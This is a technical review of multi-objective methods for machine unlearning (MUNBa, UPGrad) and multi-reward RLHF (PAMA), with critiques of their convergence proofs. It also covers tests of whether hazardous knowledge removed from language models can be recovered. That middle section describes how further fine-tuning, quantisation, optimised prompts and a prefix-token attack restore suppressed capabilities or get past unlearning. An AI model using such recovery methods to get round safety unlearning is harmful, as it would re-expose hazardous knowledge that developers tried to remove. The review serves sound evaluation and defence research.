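EUPMU limits the retain loss while lowering the forget loss. *MUNBa* (Wu and Harandi, 2024) instead gives forgetting and retention equal standing. Its method, Machine Unlearning via Nash Bargaining, models the two goals as players in a game who must agree on every update. In a weighted sum, the two gradients may conflict and the longer one may dominate the total, and the method is meant to fix both problems. According to the abstract, it reaches an equilibrium, "ensuring optimality in each objective".

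### The bargain and its closed form

MUNBa adapts Nash-MTL, a method for training one network on several tasks, which Navon, Shamsian and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game*. At each step the players choose a direction d of limited length, and the parameters move by −ηd, where η is the step size. Without an agreement, the model stays where it is. A player's utility is the dot product of d with the gradient of that player's loss, which is the rate at which the loss falls. Writing g_r and g_f for the retain and forget gradients, MUNBa solves

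maximise log(g_r·d) + log(g_f·d), subject to ‖d‖ ≤ ε.

The logarithms make equal proportional gains count equally, so doubling either utility is worth the same. John Nash showed in 1953 that only this rule satisfies four axioms. No other possible agreement may dominate the chosen one. The agreement must not change if the players swap names, or if options that nobody would choose are added. It must also stay the same if a player's utility is measured on a different scale. Navon and colleagues consider this last axiom the least natural for training a network, but they want it because it stops a long gradient from outweighing a short one.

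The first axiom, Pareto optimality, compares possible directions for one update, not possible models. *Forget or Fine-tune?* (2026) correctly says that MUNBa computes a "Pareto-optimal update direction". *On the Plasticity Collapse in Continual Machine Unlearning* (2026) says it reaches an "optimal Pareto stationary point", but that is a claim about the final model and doesn't follow from the axiom.

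At the solution, d = α_r g_r + α_f g_f, where each weight is one divided by that player's utility. Nash-MTL has to approximate the weights, but for two players Wu and Harandi derive a formula:

αᵢ = (1/‖gᵢ‖) √((1 − cos φ) / (sin² φ + ξ)).

Here φ is the angle between the gradients and ξ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Since sin² φ = (1 − cos φ)(1 + cos φ), leaving out ξ gives

d = (g_r/‖g_r‖ + g_f/‖g_f‖) / √(1 + cos φ).

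MUNBa therefore scales both gradients to length 1, adds them and rescales the sum. Navon and colleagues had already noted that their method reduces to adding normalised gradients when there are two tasks. The one-step method of Murthy and colleagues gives the same direction, although it starts from a different theory of bargaining.

The sum of the two unit gradients has a squared length of 2 + 2 cos φ, so d always has length √2. Each loss falls at a rate of ‖gᵢ‖√(1 + cos φ). For the earlier retain gradient (5, 0) and forget gradient (−2, 1), d is about (0.32, 1.38), and the retain and forget losses fall at rates of 1.62 and 0.73. To first order, both losses fall unless a gradient is zero or the two point in exactly opposite directions.

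### What the theorems prove

Under Theorem 2.9, a single step raises neither loss if each gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved, where L is the smoothness constant, and η is the smaller of 1/(Lα_r) and 1/(Lα_f). The proof is sound for gradients computed on all the data. After the step, loss i is at most its old value minus η/αᵢ plus Lη², which is no more than the old value when η ≤ 1/(Lαᵢ). The theorem is titled "Pareto improvement", but it allows both losses to stay the same.

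Suppose the retain gradient has length 0.1, the forget gradient has length 10, the angle φ between them is 120 degrees and L = 1. Then √(1 + cos φ) is 0.707, and the weights are 14.14 for retention and 0.1414 for forgetting. The largest allowed step size is 1/14.14 = 0.0707, which moves the parameters a distance of 0.1.

The shorter gradient sets this limit. If the retain gradient were a hundred times shorter, the allowed step would be too. The retain gradient is zero for a pretrained model that exactly minimises the retain loss, so the theorem allows no step from that model, however much of the data to be forgotten it has memorised.

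According to Theorem 2.10, the combined loss converges and the limit is a stationary point. The proof is that ηd goes to zero, and therefore d does too. But by the proof of Theorem 2.9, the squared length of d is always 2, so only η can go to zero.

With the stated step size, the theorem is false. Take

f₁ = ½[(x − 1)² + y²] and f₂ = ½[(x + 1)² + y²],

for which L = 1. At (0, 1), both losses equal 1 and the gradients are (−1, 1) and (1, 1). MUNBa's direction is (0, √2) and the step size is √2, so the step leads to (0, −1), where both losses are again 1. The next step leads back. The algorithm jumps between these two points for ever, although (0, 0) is better on both losses.

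Halving the step, as Navon and colleagues do for two tasks, makes the result hold. In the example, the first step then lands on (0, 0), which is Pareto optimal. In general, both losses fall by at least Lη² at every step, so if they have a lower bound, η must shrink to zero. Since η is the shorter gradient's length times √(1 + cos φ)/(2L), the length or the square root must also shrink to zero, and in either case the model approaches Pareto stationarity.

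Navon and colleagues state their results more carefully. For non-convex losses, they prove that a subsequence of the models converges to a Pareto stationary point, under the linear-independence assumption mentioned earlier. They claim Pareto optimality only for convex losses. Even then, their argument proves only weak Pareto optimality, because one of the weights could be zero.

None of this supports the claim in the abstract of *MUNBa* that any deviation from the final state would hurt both players. At (0, 0) in the example, a small move to the right lowers f₁. Two losses can both be optimal only if a single model minimises both, and then there is no trade-off to bargain over. At the end of its convergence proof, *MUNBa* states instead that any small movement helps one objective only at the other's expense. That describes a trade-off better, but it still claims more than stationarity guarantees.

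### Where training departs from the theorems

In their experiments, Wu and Harandi did not compute the step size from the weights. They list learning rates (step sizes) between 0.0001 and 0.1 for their classifiers. For Stable Diffusion they used 0.00001 with Adam, an optimiser that rescales the update separately for each parameter and so changes the update's direction.

With a constant step size and no such rescaling, every update moves the parameters by √2η, even near a stationary point, so training can't converge. In the example with gradient lengths of 0.1 and 10, a step size of 0.1 is over the limit and could raise the retain loss by up to 0.003.

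MUNBa can probably forget because it breaks the rule. MGDA barely moves when the retain gradient is tiny, but MUNBa scales that gradient to length 1 and takes a full step. The results also suggest that the retain loss rose, which Theorem 2.9 rules out. After forgetting half of CIFAR-10, the model classified 95.29% of the retained pictures correctly, compared with 100% for the retrained model. Pretrained classifiers usually fit nearly all their training data, so accuracy on the retained pictures probably fell during unlearning.

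A second departure arises when the gradients are exactly opposite. The fix suggested in Remark 2.7 is to add a little noise to a gradient so that the weights are well defined. But such a point is already Pareto stationary, so training should end there according to the convergence theorem. Suppose the gradients are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and noise changes the second to (−1, 0.01). MUNBa's direction becomes roughly (0.007, 1.414), which is almost entirely the direction of the noise and has full length. This may move the model away from a bad stationary point, but it also keeps the algorithm from stopping at a good one.

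The convergence proof also assumes the combined loss is at least zero, but Wu and Harandi describe forgetting as maximising the loss on the forget set, which leaves the forget loss unbounded below. A lower bound on the retain loss is still enough to force η to zero, because with the halved step both losses fall by at least Lη² with each update.

### Noise from small batches

The theorems use gradients over all the data, but the algorithm estimates them from small random batches. Wu and Harandi used batches of 256 images for CIFAR-10 and 8 for a celebrity face dataset. They warn that very small batches can slow convergence or harm the solution.

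The average of the batch gradients is the full gradient, so training on a fixed weighted sum moves in the right direction on average. Normalising each batch's gradient removes this guarantee. For example, let the forget gradient always be (0, 1), and let the retain gradient be (−0.1, 0) on nine batches out of ten and (1.9, 0) on the tenth. The full retain gradient is then (0.1, 0), which would give MUNBa the direction (1, 1). On the batches, its direction is (−1, 1) nine times and (1, 1) once, which averages to (−0.8, 1). Steps along (1, 1) lower the retain loss, but the batch steps raise it on average.

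This is a particular concern at the start of unlearning, when the full retain gradient may be close to zero. The retain gradients from individual batches are then mostly noise, and MUNBa gives that noise the same weight as the forget gradient.

Researchers have studied the similar bias in MGDA. The first version of MGDA for random batches needed batch sizes that grew in proportion to the number of steps, according to *Direction-oriented Multi-objective Learning* (2023). Chen (2026), in *Improved Convergence Rates for Stochastic Multi-Gradient Descent which Close the Gap*, gives a sharper analysis of that version. For two losses and a constant step size, the expected squared length of the shortest weighted average of the full gradients is at most

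C/T + 8σ² × (the average of 1/batch size over the run),

where T is the number of steps, σ² measures the noise from a single example and C depends on the starting loss and the step size. If the batches keep growing, the whole bound goes to zero. If their size is fixed at b, the bound never falls below 8σ²/b. It also applies to a model picked at random from the run, and Chen notes that the last model has no guarantee.

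Other methods correct the bias without larger batches. The method in *Mitigating Gradient Bias in Multi-objective Learning* keeps a running average of each objective's gradient, and several others draw independent batches. MUNBa does neither. Even if it did, the MGDA theorems wouldn't cover MUNBa, because MGDA's direction shrinks near a stationary point while MUNBa's stays the same length.

### How well MUNBa unlearns

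Wu and Harandi compared MUNBa with retraining on four measures: accuracy on the forgotten, retained and test data, and a membership attack like the one in the EUPMU tests. The average gap is the mean absolute difference from the retrained model across the four measures, so lower is better. The table also includes two strong competing methods, SalUn and Scissorhands, the second of which is an earlier method by Wu and Harandi.

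| Data to forget | MUNBa | SalUn | Scissorhands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of CIFAR-10 pictures | 0.97 | 1.24 | 1.62 |
| 50% of CIFAR-10 pictures | 5.18 | 2.18 | 3.29 |
| 10% of celebrity identities | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| 50% of celebrity identities | 0.97 | 2.01 | 0.51 |
| One class of house-number digits | 1.40 | 1.41 | 1.21 |

MUNBa was the best method tested when the forget set was a tenth of the data, but not in the other three cases. When the forget set was half of CIFAR-10, MUNBa's results were far from the retrained model's, mostly because of the membership attack, where MUNBa scored 31.01 and the retrained model 19.13. A higher score means the forgotten pictures look less like training data, so by this measure MUNBa overshot the retrained model.

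Wu and Harandi also used MUNBa to make CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, forget one breed of pet. Accuracy on that breed fell from 52.19% to 2.5%, while accuracy on ImageNet, a large general collection of pictures, fell only from 60.09% to 59.36%. Scissorhands removed the breed completely but cut ImageNet accuracy to 37.97%. When the task was to forget three breeds, CLIP still recognised them 32.5% of the time after MUNBa.

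MUNBa's most impressive results are for removing nudity from Stable Diffusion. SalUn's images contained slightly fewer exposed body parts than MUNBa's, but SalUn worsened the image-quality score from 15.97 to 25.06 (lower is better), while MUNBa left it almost unchanged at 15.92. Wu and Harandi then ran an attack that searches for five tokens (words or word fragments) to put before a prompt to make the model produce nudity again. It succeeded on 3.52% of 142 prompts against MUNBa, 11.27% against SalUn and 73.24% against ESD, the only method with better image quality than MUNBa, by a slight margin. This is good evidence that MUNBa is robust to one kind of attack, although Wu and Harandi also show examples where it fails to remove nudity.

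The experiments don't show how much of this success comes from bargaining, because the rival methods also differ from MUNBa in other ways, such as which parameters they change. Wu and Harandi compare MUNBa with weighted sums at five settings, but only on the angles and relative lengths of the gradients, not on how well the models unlearn.

### Can stationarity explain better unlearning?

Khosrowshahli and colleagues better isolate the effect of the combination rule. In their framework, Reference-Aligned UnLearning (RAUL), they keep the two losses the same and compare a fixed weighted sum with UPGrad, which is the same calculation as PCGrad when there are two losses.

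Unlike the abstract of *MUNBa*, their paper doesn't present stationarity as optimality, but it slightly overstates its case in saying that UPGrad stops at exactly the stationary points. Every point where UPGrad stops is stationary, but it doesn't stop at a point where only the retain gradient is zero, because it still follows the forget gradient. For unlearning, this is an advantage over MGDA, which does stop there.

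UPGrad had the smaller average gap to retraining in all four comparisons on CIFAR-10:

| Share forgotten | Target for predictions | Weighted sum | UPGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Uniform guesses | 3.24 | 2.53 |
| 10% | Predictions on held-out pictures | 2.72 | 2.23 |
| 50% | Uniform guesses | 10.70 | 6.75 |
| 50% | Predictions on held-out pictures | 9.52 | 9.22 |

Khosrowshahli and colleagues suggest that the Pareto stationary points UPGrad reaches correspond to better unlearning. But training on a weighted sum also reaches a Pareto stationary point if it converges, so stationarity can't explain the difference. The two methods may approach different stationary points, or stop at different distances from one, but the paper measures neither. It also compares UPGrad with only one fixed weighting, so better weights might do as well as UPGrad.

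The spread across runs makes the smaller differences hard to interpret. Each figure for RAUL averages six runs with different step sizes, from 0.001 to 0.05, so it mixes good settings with bad ones. The same kind of averaging gives SalUn a gap of 8.72 for forgetting 10% of CIFAR-10, compared with 1.24 in Wu and Harandi's experiments. RAUL's 2.23 therefore can't be compared with MUNBa's 0.97. UPGrad had the larger spread in 14 of the 16 pairs of scores that Khosrowshahli and colleagues report, although they cite the "lower variance" of its runs.

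The largest difference, 6.75 against 10.70, also depends on the retrained model mentioned earlier, which had a high error rate on the forgotten half of CIFAR-10. That model got only 79.74% of the test pictures right, while Wu and Harandi's retrained model got 91.71%. With 10% removed, the two papers' retrained models agree to within half a point on every measure. Using Wu and Harandi's model as the reference for the 50% test reverses the result for uniform guesses, with average scores giving a gap of about 5.4 for UPGrad and 4.5 for the weighted sum. With held-out pictures, UPGrad's lead grows from 0.3 to about 0.8.

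## Tests of whether unlearned knowledge is gone

The theorems about EUPMU and MUNBa concern two training losses, and a model can do well on both while retaining the knowledge it was meant to lose. The best evidence on this comes from language models trained to forget hazardous information. Researchers usually judge such a model by plotting its score on hazardous questions against its score on general ones.

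### How WMDP measures forgetting

The most common test comes from *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024). The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a set of about 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. To avoid publishing dangerous information, the questions cover topics close to the hazardous ones, such as precursors and components. Each question has four options, so a model that knows nothing should get 25% right by guessing, which is the target score for unlearning methods. To measure utility, researchers mostly use MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions on many academic subjects.

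Li and colleagues also introduced an unlearning method, now known as RMU. It disrupts the model's internal activations on hazardous text and keeps those on ordinary text close to the original. On the model Zephyr-7B, it cut accuracy on the biosecurity questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, while MMLU fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. RMU dominated all three rival methods tested. Li and colleagues then tried to recover the knowledge by reading the model's activations and by attacking it with optimised prompts. Both attempts failed, and the researchers concluded that RMU did more than hide the information.

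Later in 2024, Łucki and colleagues contradicted that conclusion. According to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), they found that light further training restored most of the hazardous abilities and that existing methods mainly obscured knowledge.

The 25% target may be too low. *SHRED* (2026) finds that many WMDP questions depend on knowledge from outside the forget set, the texts that the methods train on to unlearn hazardous knowledge. A method that erased exactly the influence of the forget set could therefore score well above 25%. One that reaches 25% has either removed knowledge that the model learned elsewhere or damaged its ability to answer questions. An average over all of MMLU can also hide damage to neighbouring subjects. For example, RMU sharply lowered Zephyr's scores on introductory virology and computer security. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant,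 Glazer and Fetaya, 2026) criticises existing benchmarks for omitting harmless questions close to the hazardous topic and attempts to extract the unlearned knowledge.

### Asking for answers in words

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, applied twelve unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and asked the WMDP questions both as the usual multiple choice and in an open-ended format. In the open-ended format, the model wrote its own answer, and another model judged whether that answer implied the correct one. Guessing rarely works in this format, so a model without the knowledge should score close to zero.

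The original model scored 70% on written answers. After RMU, it scored 27% on multiple choice, which is near chance, but 16% of its written answers were still correct. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) trains the model to make the forget texts less likely than the original model did. After NPO, the model scored almost the same on multiple choice, 28%, but only 2% on written answers.

The NPO model often wrote gibberish, so its 2% doesn't necessarily mean better forgetting. On a second model, Qwen2.5-14B, NPO and RMU had similar MMLU scores of 72% and 76%, but RMU still solved 90% of a set of school maths problems and NPO solved none. The multiple-choice plot therefore did not show the leftover knowledge or the damage to the model's ability to write. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) also reports that changing the question format can drastically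 change which method seems to work.

### Training the model further

Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, gave unlearned models a fixed amount of further training and retested them. Some of their results for Llama-3.1-8B are below, with all scores in percent. The share recovered is how much of the lost biosecurity accuracy came back after the further training.

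| Method | Biosecurity score after unlearning | Biosecurity score after further training | Share recovered | MMLU after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 69.8 | – | – | 66.3 |
| RMU | 32.9 | 69.4 | 99 | 64.3 |
| Adaptive RMU | 26.9 | 68.7 | 97 | 60.4 |
| NPO | 52.9 | 69.4 | 98 | 63.1 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.7 | 24.7 | 0 | 26.9 |

RMU dominates NPO on the plot, scoring much better on forgetting and slightly better on utility. After further training, the two models had the same biosecurity score, within half a point of the original model's.

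The model unlearned with gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the forget texts, recovered none of the forgotten knowledge. But it was already close to chance on MMLU, so it had lost nearly all its other knowledge too. It is still on the empirical front for these two scores, because no other model tested matched it on both. Ataee and Triantafillou ran this test on eleven methods with Llama-3.1-8B, and none produced a model that forgot substantially, kept its general ability and stayed that way. Even a collapse may not be permanent, since a Zephyr-7B model unlearned with gradient ascent regained about 17 points of accuracy on hazardous questions.

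*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) similarly found in its main experiments that no method produced irreversible forgetting without harming the rest of the model. A more restricted test did seem to find some forgetting that met both conditions.

Recovering unlearned facts through further training does not by itself show that they were still in the model, because the training might have taught them again. Researchers therefore need to distinguish removing knowledge from suppressing it, which only stops the model from expressing it. A practical standard for removal is that the model relearns the material no faster than a model that never had it would learn it.

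In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained one small language model on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs in both languages until the two behaved almost identically. When both models were trained further on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster than the English-only model. A randomly initialized model trained to copy the same outputs learned Korean at about the English-only model's speed. The bilingual model's parameters had therefore retained something useful for learning Korean that did not affect its outputs.

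This also weakens the image-classifier tests of EUPMU and MUNBa, which used a retrained model's accuracy as the target. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, unlearning produced a far closer match without removing the knowledge.

The kind of further training also matters. Fan and colleagues trained their two unlearned Qwen models on hazard-related text and, separately, on three unrelated tasks. Lower scores mean more of the forgetting survived.

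| Hazardous-question accuracy (%) | RMU | NPO |
|---|---|---|
| After unlearning | 32 | 36 |
| After related training | 79 | 69 |
| After unrelated training (three tasks) | 32 to 36 | 53 to 70 |

RMU held up better under unrelated training and NPO under related training, so neither model is more durable overall. The results for unrelated training matter even without an attacker, because ordinary fine-tuning can undo unlearning much as it can undo safety training.

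### Compressing the model

To run models cheaply, developers often store each parameter with fewer bits, which rounds it to one of a small number of values. If unlearning moved a parameter only slightly, rounding may give it the same value it would have had without unlearning. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues, 2026) finds that the changes made by standard unlearning are often so small that rounding to 4 bits erases them.

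The effect depends on what the model has to forget. On MUSE, a benchmark for removing the content of particular books and news articles, Fan and colleagues found that 4-bit rounding raised an NPO model's score for knowledge of the forgotten books from 2.1 to 30.3. On WMDP, the same rounding left NPO's accuracy at 28% and changed RMU's only from 27% to 26%. Passing a compression test is therefore weak evidence that unlearning will withstand further training, which restored nearly all the lost accuracy on WMDP.

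### Why the plot cannot show durability

A Pareto claim applies to a single setting θ of the parameters, so it can't show whether forgetting lasts. That depends on the forget loss F(θ + δ) for all the changes δ that later training or compression might make, and on how the model responds to prompts outside the forget set. Gradients at θ can't show this either. At a minimum of the forget loss, for example, the gradient is zero whether the loss rises slowly or steeply nearby.

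A model with three parameters, a, b and c, illustrates this. It extends an example from *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026). Suppose that the hazardous question x is either 1 or −1, the correct answer is x, and the model answers abx. The model answers correctly if ab = 1, and its output contains no information about the correct answer if ab = 0. Let the forget loss be ½(ab)² and the retain loss ½(c − 1)².

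| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (a, b, c) | (0, 10, 1) | (0, 0, 0.8) |
| Forget loss | 0 | 0 |
| Retain loss | 0 | 0.02 |
| Largest ab after moving the parameters by 0.1 | about 1 | 0.005 |

P dominates Q, and no model dominates P because P has the lowest possible value of both losses. But a single gradient step of size 0.01 on the hazardous task raises a from 0 to 0.1, which fully restores P's knowledge. The same training leaves Q unchanged because its gradient is zero, and no change to Q of length 0.1 raises ab above 0.005.

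Forgetting can be durable here without any loss of utility. The model (0, 0, 1) protects the forgetting as well as Q does, and both its losses are zero, so it falls on the same point as P in the forget-retain plot.

### Training for durability

Some methods include later changes in the training objective. Sharpness-aware unlearning replaces F(θ) with the worst forget loss nearby,

max F(θ + δ) over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ,

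where ρ sets the size of the neighbourhood. With ρ = 0.1, this loss is about 0.5 for P and 0.00001 for Q, so P no longer dominates. Another approach, tampering attack resistance (TAR), simulates attacks during training and adjusts the model to withstand them.

Fan and colleagues found that most durability designs helped forgetting last through further training, both related and unrelated, although one that added adversarial training to RMU gave no consistent gain. TAR models performed markedly worse than RMU models on tasks with written answers. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports that a small amount of further training raised an NPO model's biosecurity accuracy from 26% to 63%. With the paper's durability method added to NPO, accuracy after the same training was 36%.

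Lee and colleagues' method, UNDO, first suppresses the knowledge in the usual way. It then damages all the parameters by shrinking them and adding noise, and repairs the model by training it to copy the suppressed model's outputs. More damage makes the forgetting more durable, but the repair then takes more compute. In their language and arithmetic tests, the strongest setting matched a model retrained on filtered data while using 60 to 80% as much compute. On WMDP, UNDO slowed relearning, but its MMLU score was 4.88% lower on average, and other methods achieved a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues attribute this to using too little data in the repair stage.

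Intervening during the original training may work better than unlearning afterwards. *DETER* (2026) filters a subject out of the data and also suppresses it during training. In tests that used medical knowledge as a proxy for hazardous knowledge, this made the subject harder to learn later than filtering alone or unlearning did. The largest model tested had only a billion parameters.

It is not certain that filtering slows relearning. Rosati and colleagues rescaled some parameters of a filtered 6.9-billion-parameter model without changing its answers. With further training, the rescaled model reached nearly the same accuracy on the training questions as an unfiltered model. The resistance to relearning measured in such tests may therefore partly reflect the particular parameter values used to represent the model, rather than gaps in what it has learned.

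### Durability as a third objective

A developer could score each model on forgetting, retention, and accuracy after a standard set of later changes. This would distinguish P from (0, 0, 1), which the two-loss plot cannot do. It would also show that RMU's lead over NPO on Llama-3.1-8B is temporary.

Pareto optimality for forgetting, retention and durability would not ensure that a model is durable. If a model is Pareto optimal for forgetting and retention, and no other model has the same two losses, it stays Pareto optimal when durability is added, however fragile it is. Any model that dominated it on all three objectives would also dominate it on the first two. Pareto stationarity does not ensure durability either, because a point that is stationary for two losses is also stationary for three, with a weight of zero on the third. To rule out fragile models, the developer would have to set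 a minimum level of durability.

The third score would also cover only the changes that someone thought to include. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that each existing method trains against a narrow class of tampering. Rosati and colleagues prove that recovery is not guaranteed to be slow even when a model's outputs contain no hazardous information. A guarantee would need to limit how much progress any permitted attack could make during training, which is much harder to establish than the value of a loss at one point.

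### When suppression is enough

Suppression can be enough when users can reach a model only through its developer's service and cannot change its parameters. Li and colleagues designed their main evaluation for this case. The tests should then check whether users can get the knowledge out with prompts, and should include written answers, rephrased questions and deliberate attacks. The developer should run them on the compressed version that users will reach and repeat them after any fine-tuning. If customers can fine-tune the model through the service, the developer can apply unlearning again before making the result available, as Li and colleagues suggest.

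Suppressing knowledge isn't enough when anyone can download a model's parameters, because the developer can't control how other people train the model further or repeat the unlearning afterwards. The evidence from Llama-3.1-8B suggests that unlearning which brings hazardous-question scores near chance at release would give little protection against someone willing to train the model further.

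## Reinforcement learning from several reward models (PAMA)

Unlearning methods compute their losses on fixed collections of text or pictures, but much of the training that makes chatbots helpful and harmless scores answers that the model writes during training. The best-known technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect people's preferences between pairs of answers and train a reward model to predict those preferences. Finally, the language model answers many prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely.

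The size of each change depends on the answer's advantage, which is how far its score lies above or below the model's average for that prompt. Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. The usual algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), estimates an advantage for every token, but the arithmetic is the same for whole answers. PPO also stops raising an answer's probability once it has risen by a set proportion, often 20%.

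With several reward models, each answer has an advantage for each reward, and these advantages may conflict. A developer can add them with fixed weights or look for an update that improves every reward, as MGDA does. But MGDA needs a separate gradient for each reward, and each gradient has billions of entries in a large model. *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) proposes PAMA, which needs less computation because it combines the advantages instead of the gradients.

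### Replacing gradients with single numbers

PAMA first replaces every negative advantage with zero, so training uses A = max(A′, 0), where A′ is the estimated advantage. He and Maghsudi argue that this makes training more stable because errors and ambiguous examples no longer cause large swings.

The next step simplifies MGDA's min-norm problem, which is to find the shortest weighted average of the gradients. Let π be the probability that the model gives to a particular token, and π_ref the probability that the model gave it before reinforcement learning. Up to its sign, the gradient of loss i for that token is I(Aᵢ)∇π/π_ref. Here I(Aᵢ) is the clipped advantage, or zero if the token has reached PPO's limit. For weights cᵢ that are non-negative and sum to one, this gives

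‖Σ cᵢ∇Lᵢ‖² ≤ (Σ cᵢI(Aᵢ))² × ‖∇π/π_ref‖².

MGDA would choose the weights that minimise the left side. PAMA minimises the first factor on the right, which contains only one number per reward. Sener and Koltun's faster variant of MGDA relies on a similar bound.

This smaller problem has a simple solution. A weighted average of several numbers can take any value between the smallest and the largest. If some are positive and some negative, the average closest to zero is zero itself. If all are positive, it is the smallest. After clipping none is negative, so below PPO's limit the whole procedure reduces to

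combined advantage = max(0, smallest A′ᵢ).

The table compares this rule with two others for an answer scored on helpfulness and harmlessness.

| Advantages (helpfulness, harmlessness) | Equal-weight average | Min-norm without clipping | PAMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3, −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, −3 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| −2, −0.5 | −1.25 | −0.5 | 0 |

He and Maghsudi estimate that, with ten rewards and ten billion parameters, PAMA needs 10 operations where earlier methods need about a trillion. These figures cover only the choice of weights, and every method must still run a backward pass to update the network. PAMA still saves computation because it needs only one backward pass for all the rewards together, and He and Maghsudi fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on a single graphics card.

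### What happens to harmful answers

PAMA never directly reinforces an answer that any reward model scores below average, which is useful for safety. In the second row of the table, a helpful but somewhat harmful answer has an advantage of 3 for helpfulness and −1 for harmlessness. Equal weights would make this answer more likely, while PAMA does not directly change its probability.

However, PAMA never directly makes a harmful answer less likely either. If an answer has advantages of 1 and −3, equal weights would lower its probability, but PAMA does not update on it. PAMA also does not update on an answer whose advantages are both negative. This is because of the clipping, without which the min-norm rule would have lowered the answer's probability.

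An ignored answer can still become rarer, because probabilities sum to one and raising the probability of other answers lowers its own. With a single reward, this indirect effect may be enough, since at least one answer is above average unless all of them score the same. In *ReLU to the Rescue*, Jesson, Lu and colleagues (2023) studied this kind of clipping with one reward and proved that updating only on positive advantages maximises a lower bound on the expected reward plus an extra term. Combined with two other changes, the clipping beat PPO on simulated control tasks and a set of video games.

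With two rewards, the indirect effect can disappear. Suppose a model gives answers X, Y and Z to a prompt, each a third of the time.

| Answer | Helpfulness advantage | Harmlessness advantage | Equal-weight average | PAMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Y | −1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Z | −2 | −2 | −2 | 0 |

PAMA's combined advantage is zero for every answer, so the model doesn't change and keeps giving Z. But a model that gave X half the time and Y the other half would average one point higher on both rewards. Even a slight shift from Z towards X and Y would improve both averages at a nonzero rate, so the original model is not Pareto stationary for the two average rewards. Training on an equal-weight sum of the rewards would make this shift.

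He and Maghsudi interpret a combined value of zero as a sign that training has reached a Pareto stationary point. In this example, clipping produces the zero for Z. The zeros for X and Y arise because PAMA chooses new weights for each answer, putting all the weight on harmlessness for X and all of it on helpfulness for Y. But Pareto stationarity requires a single set of weights for the full gradients, which include every answer's contribution.

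The derivation leaves out the averaging over answers, which He and Maghsudi say "does not affect the theoretical derivation". But if PAMA used the same weights for a whole batch, each reward would have a list of advantages instead of a single number, and the simple formula would no longer solve the problem. Noise in the estimated advantages might move a real model away from the point in the example, but the theory does not guarantee this.

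### The guarantee and its proof

He and Maghsudi claim more in their abstract than in their theorem. In the abstract, they say that PAMA converges to a Pareto stationary point, which they describe as one where improving any objective must make another worse. The pair of polynomials with a stationary point at x = 1 is a counterexample to this common description. Their formal definition is the standard one, and they correctly call stationarity a necessary condition for Pareto optimality. In the appendix, they note that stationarity is the best guarantee available for current gradient-based methods.

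The theorem itself, Theorem 2, has a gap in its proof. Write J for ∇π, η for the step size, κ for the smoothness constant and g for the combined slope, so that each step moves the parameters by −ηgJ. For step sizes up to 2/κ, the proof states that one step lowers loss i by at least

(η/g)(I(Aᵢ) − g)‖gJ‖².

He and Maghsudi add up these decreases over all steps. Because the loss is bounded, the total must be finite. They conclude that the squared lengths ‖gJ‖² also have a finite sum, so the update must shrink to zero.

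That conclusion would follow if the factor (I(Aᵢ) − g)/g stayed above some positive number. But PAMA sets the combined value to the smallest clipped advantage, so the factor is zero for the objective with that advantage. With advantages of 2 and 0.5, it is 3 for the first objective and 0 for the second. The bound then shows only that the second loss doesn't rise, which would be true no matter how long the updates stayed large. This calculation leaves out π_ref, which the paper includes in g and which can make the factor for the weakest objective negative. The bound on the first loss doesn't complete the proof either, because nothing keeps the first advantage larger than the second by a fixed proportion.

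This happens because the theorem allows a step size of exactly 2/κ. On the loss ½κx², the model then jumps between x and −x forever, as in the MUNBa counterexample. The theorem also allows a step size of zero, at which the model never moves.

This part of the proof is easy to repair by requiring a step size strictly between zero and 2/κ. With η = 1/κ, for instance, each step lowers every loss by at least ‖gJ‖²/(2κ), so the squared lengths have a finite sum. As of January 2026, He and Maghsudi had posted only the original version of the preprint. The conference version repeats the gloss and the theorem but has no appendices, so it contains no corrected proof.

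The proof has other gaps even after this repair. It adds up changes in one fixed loss, but an advantage measures an answer against the current model's average, so the loss changes as the model learns. The proof also assumes that gradients change smoothly, whereas PPO's limit makes the slope drop suddenly to zero. Finally, the theorem concerns clipped advantages. In the three-answer example, PAMA's update is already zero, so a proof that the update shrinks to zero would not rule out a model that kept giving Z.

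### PAMA's results

He and Maghsudi compared PAMA with a fixed weighted sum and a baseline they call MGDA-UB, after Sener and Koltun's method. By their description, the baseline chooses its weights with the same formula as PAMA but keeps the negative advantages. They trained GPT-2 (125 million parameters) to write long, positive film reviews and LLaMA-2 7B to give long, harmless answers. The table shows the average rewards on test prompts, where higher is better.

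| Method | GPT-2: sentiment | GPT-2: length | LLaMA-2: harmlessness | LLaMA-2: length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGDA-UB | 1.4734 | 1.1943 | −0.2844 | 9.0842 |
| Weighted sum | 1.6224 | 1.2288 | −0.1313 | 5.3502 |
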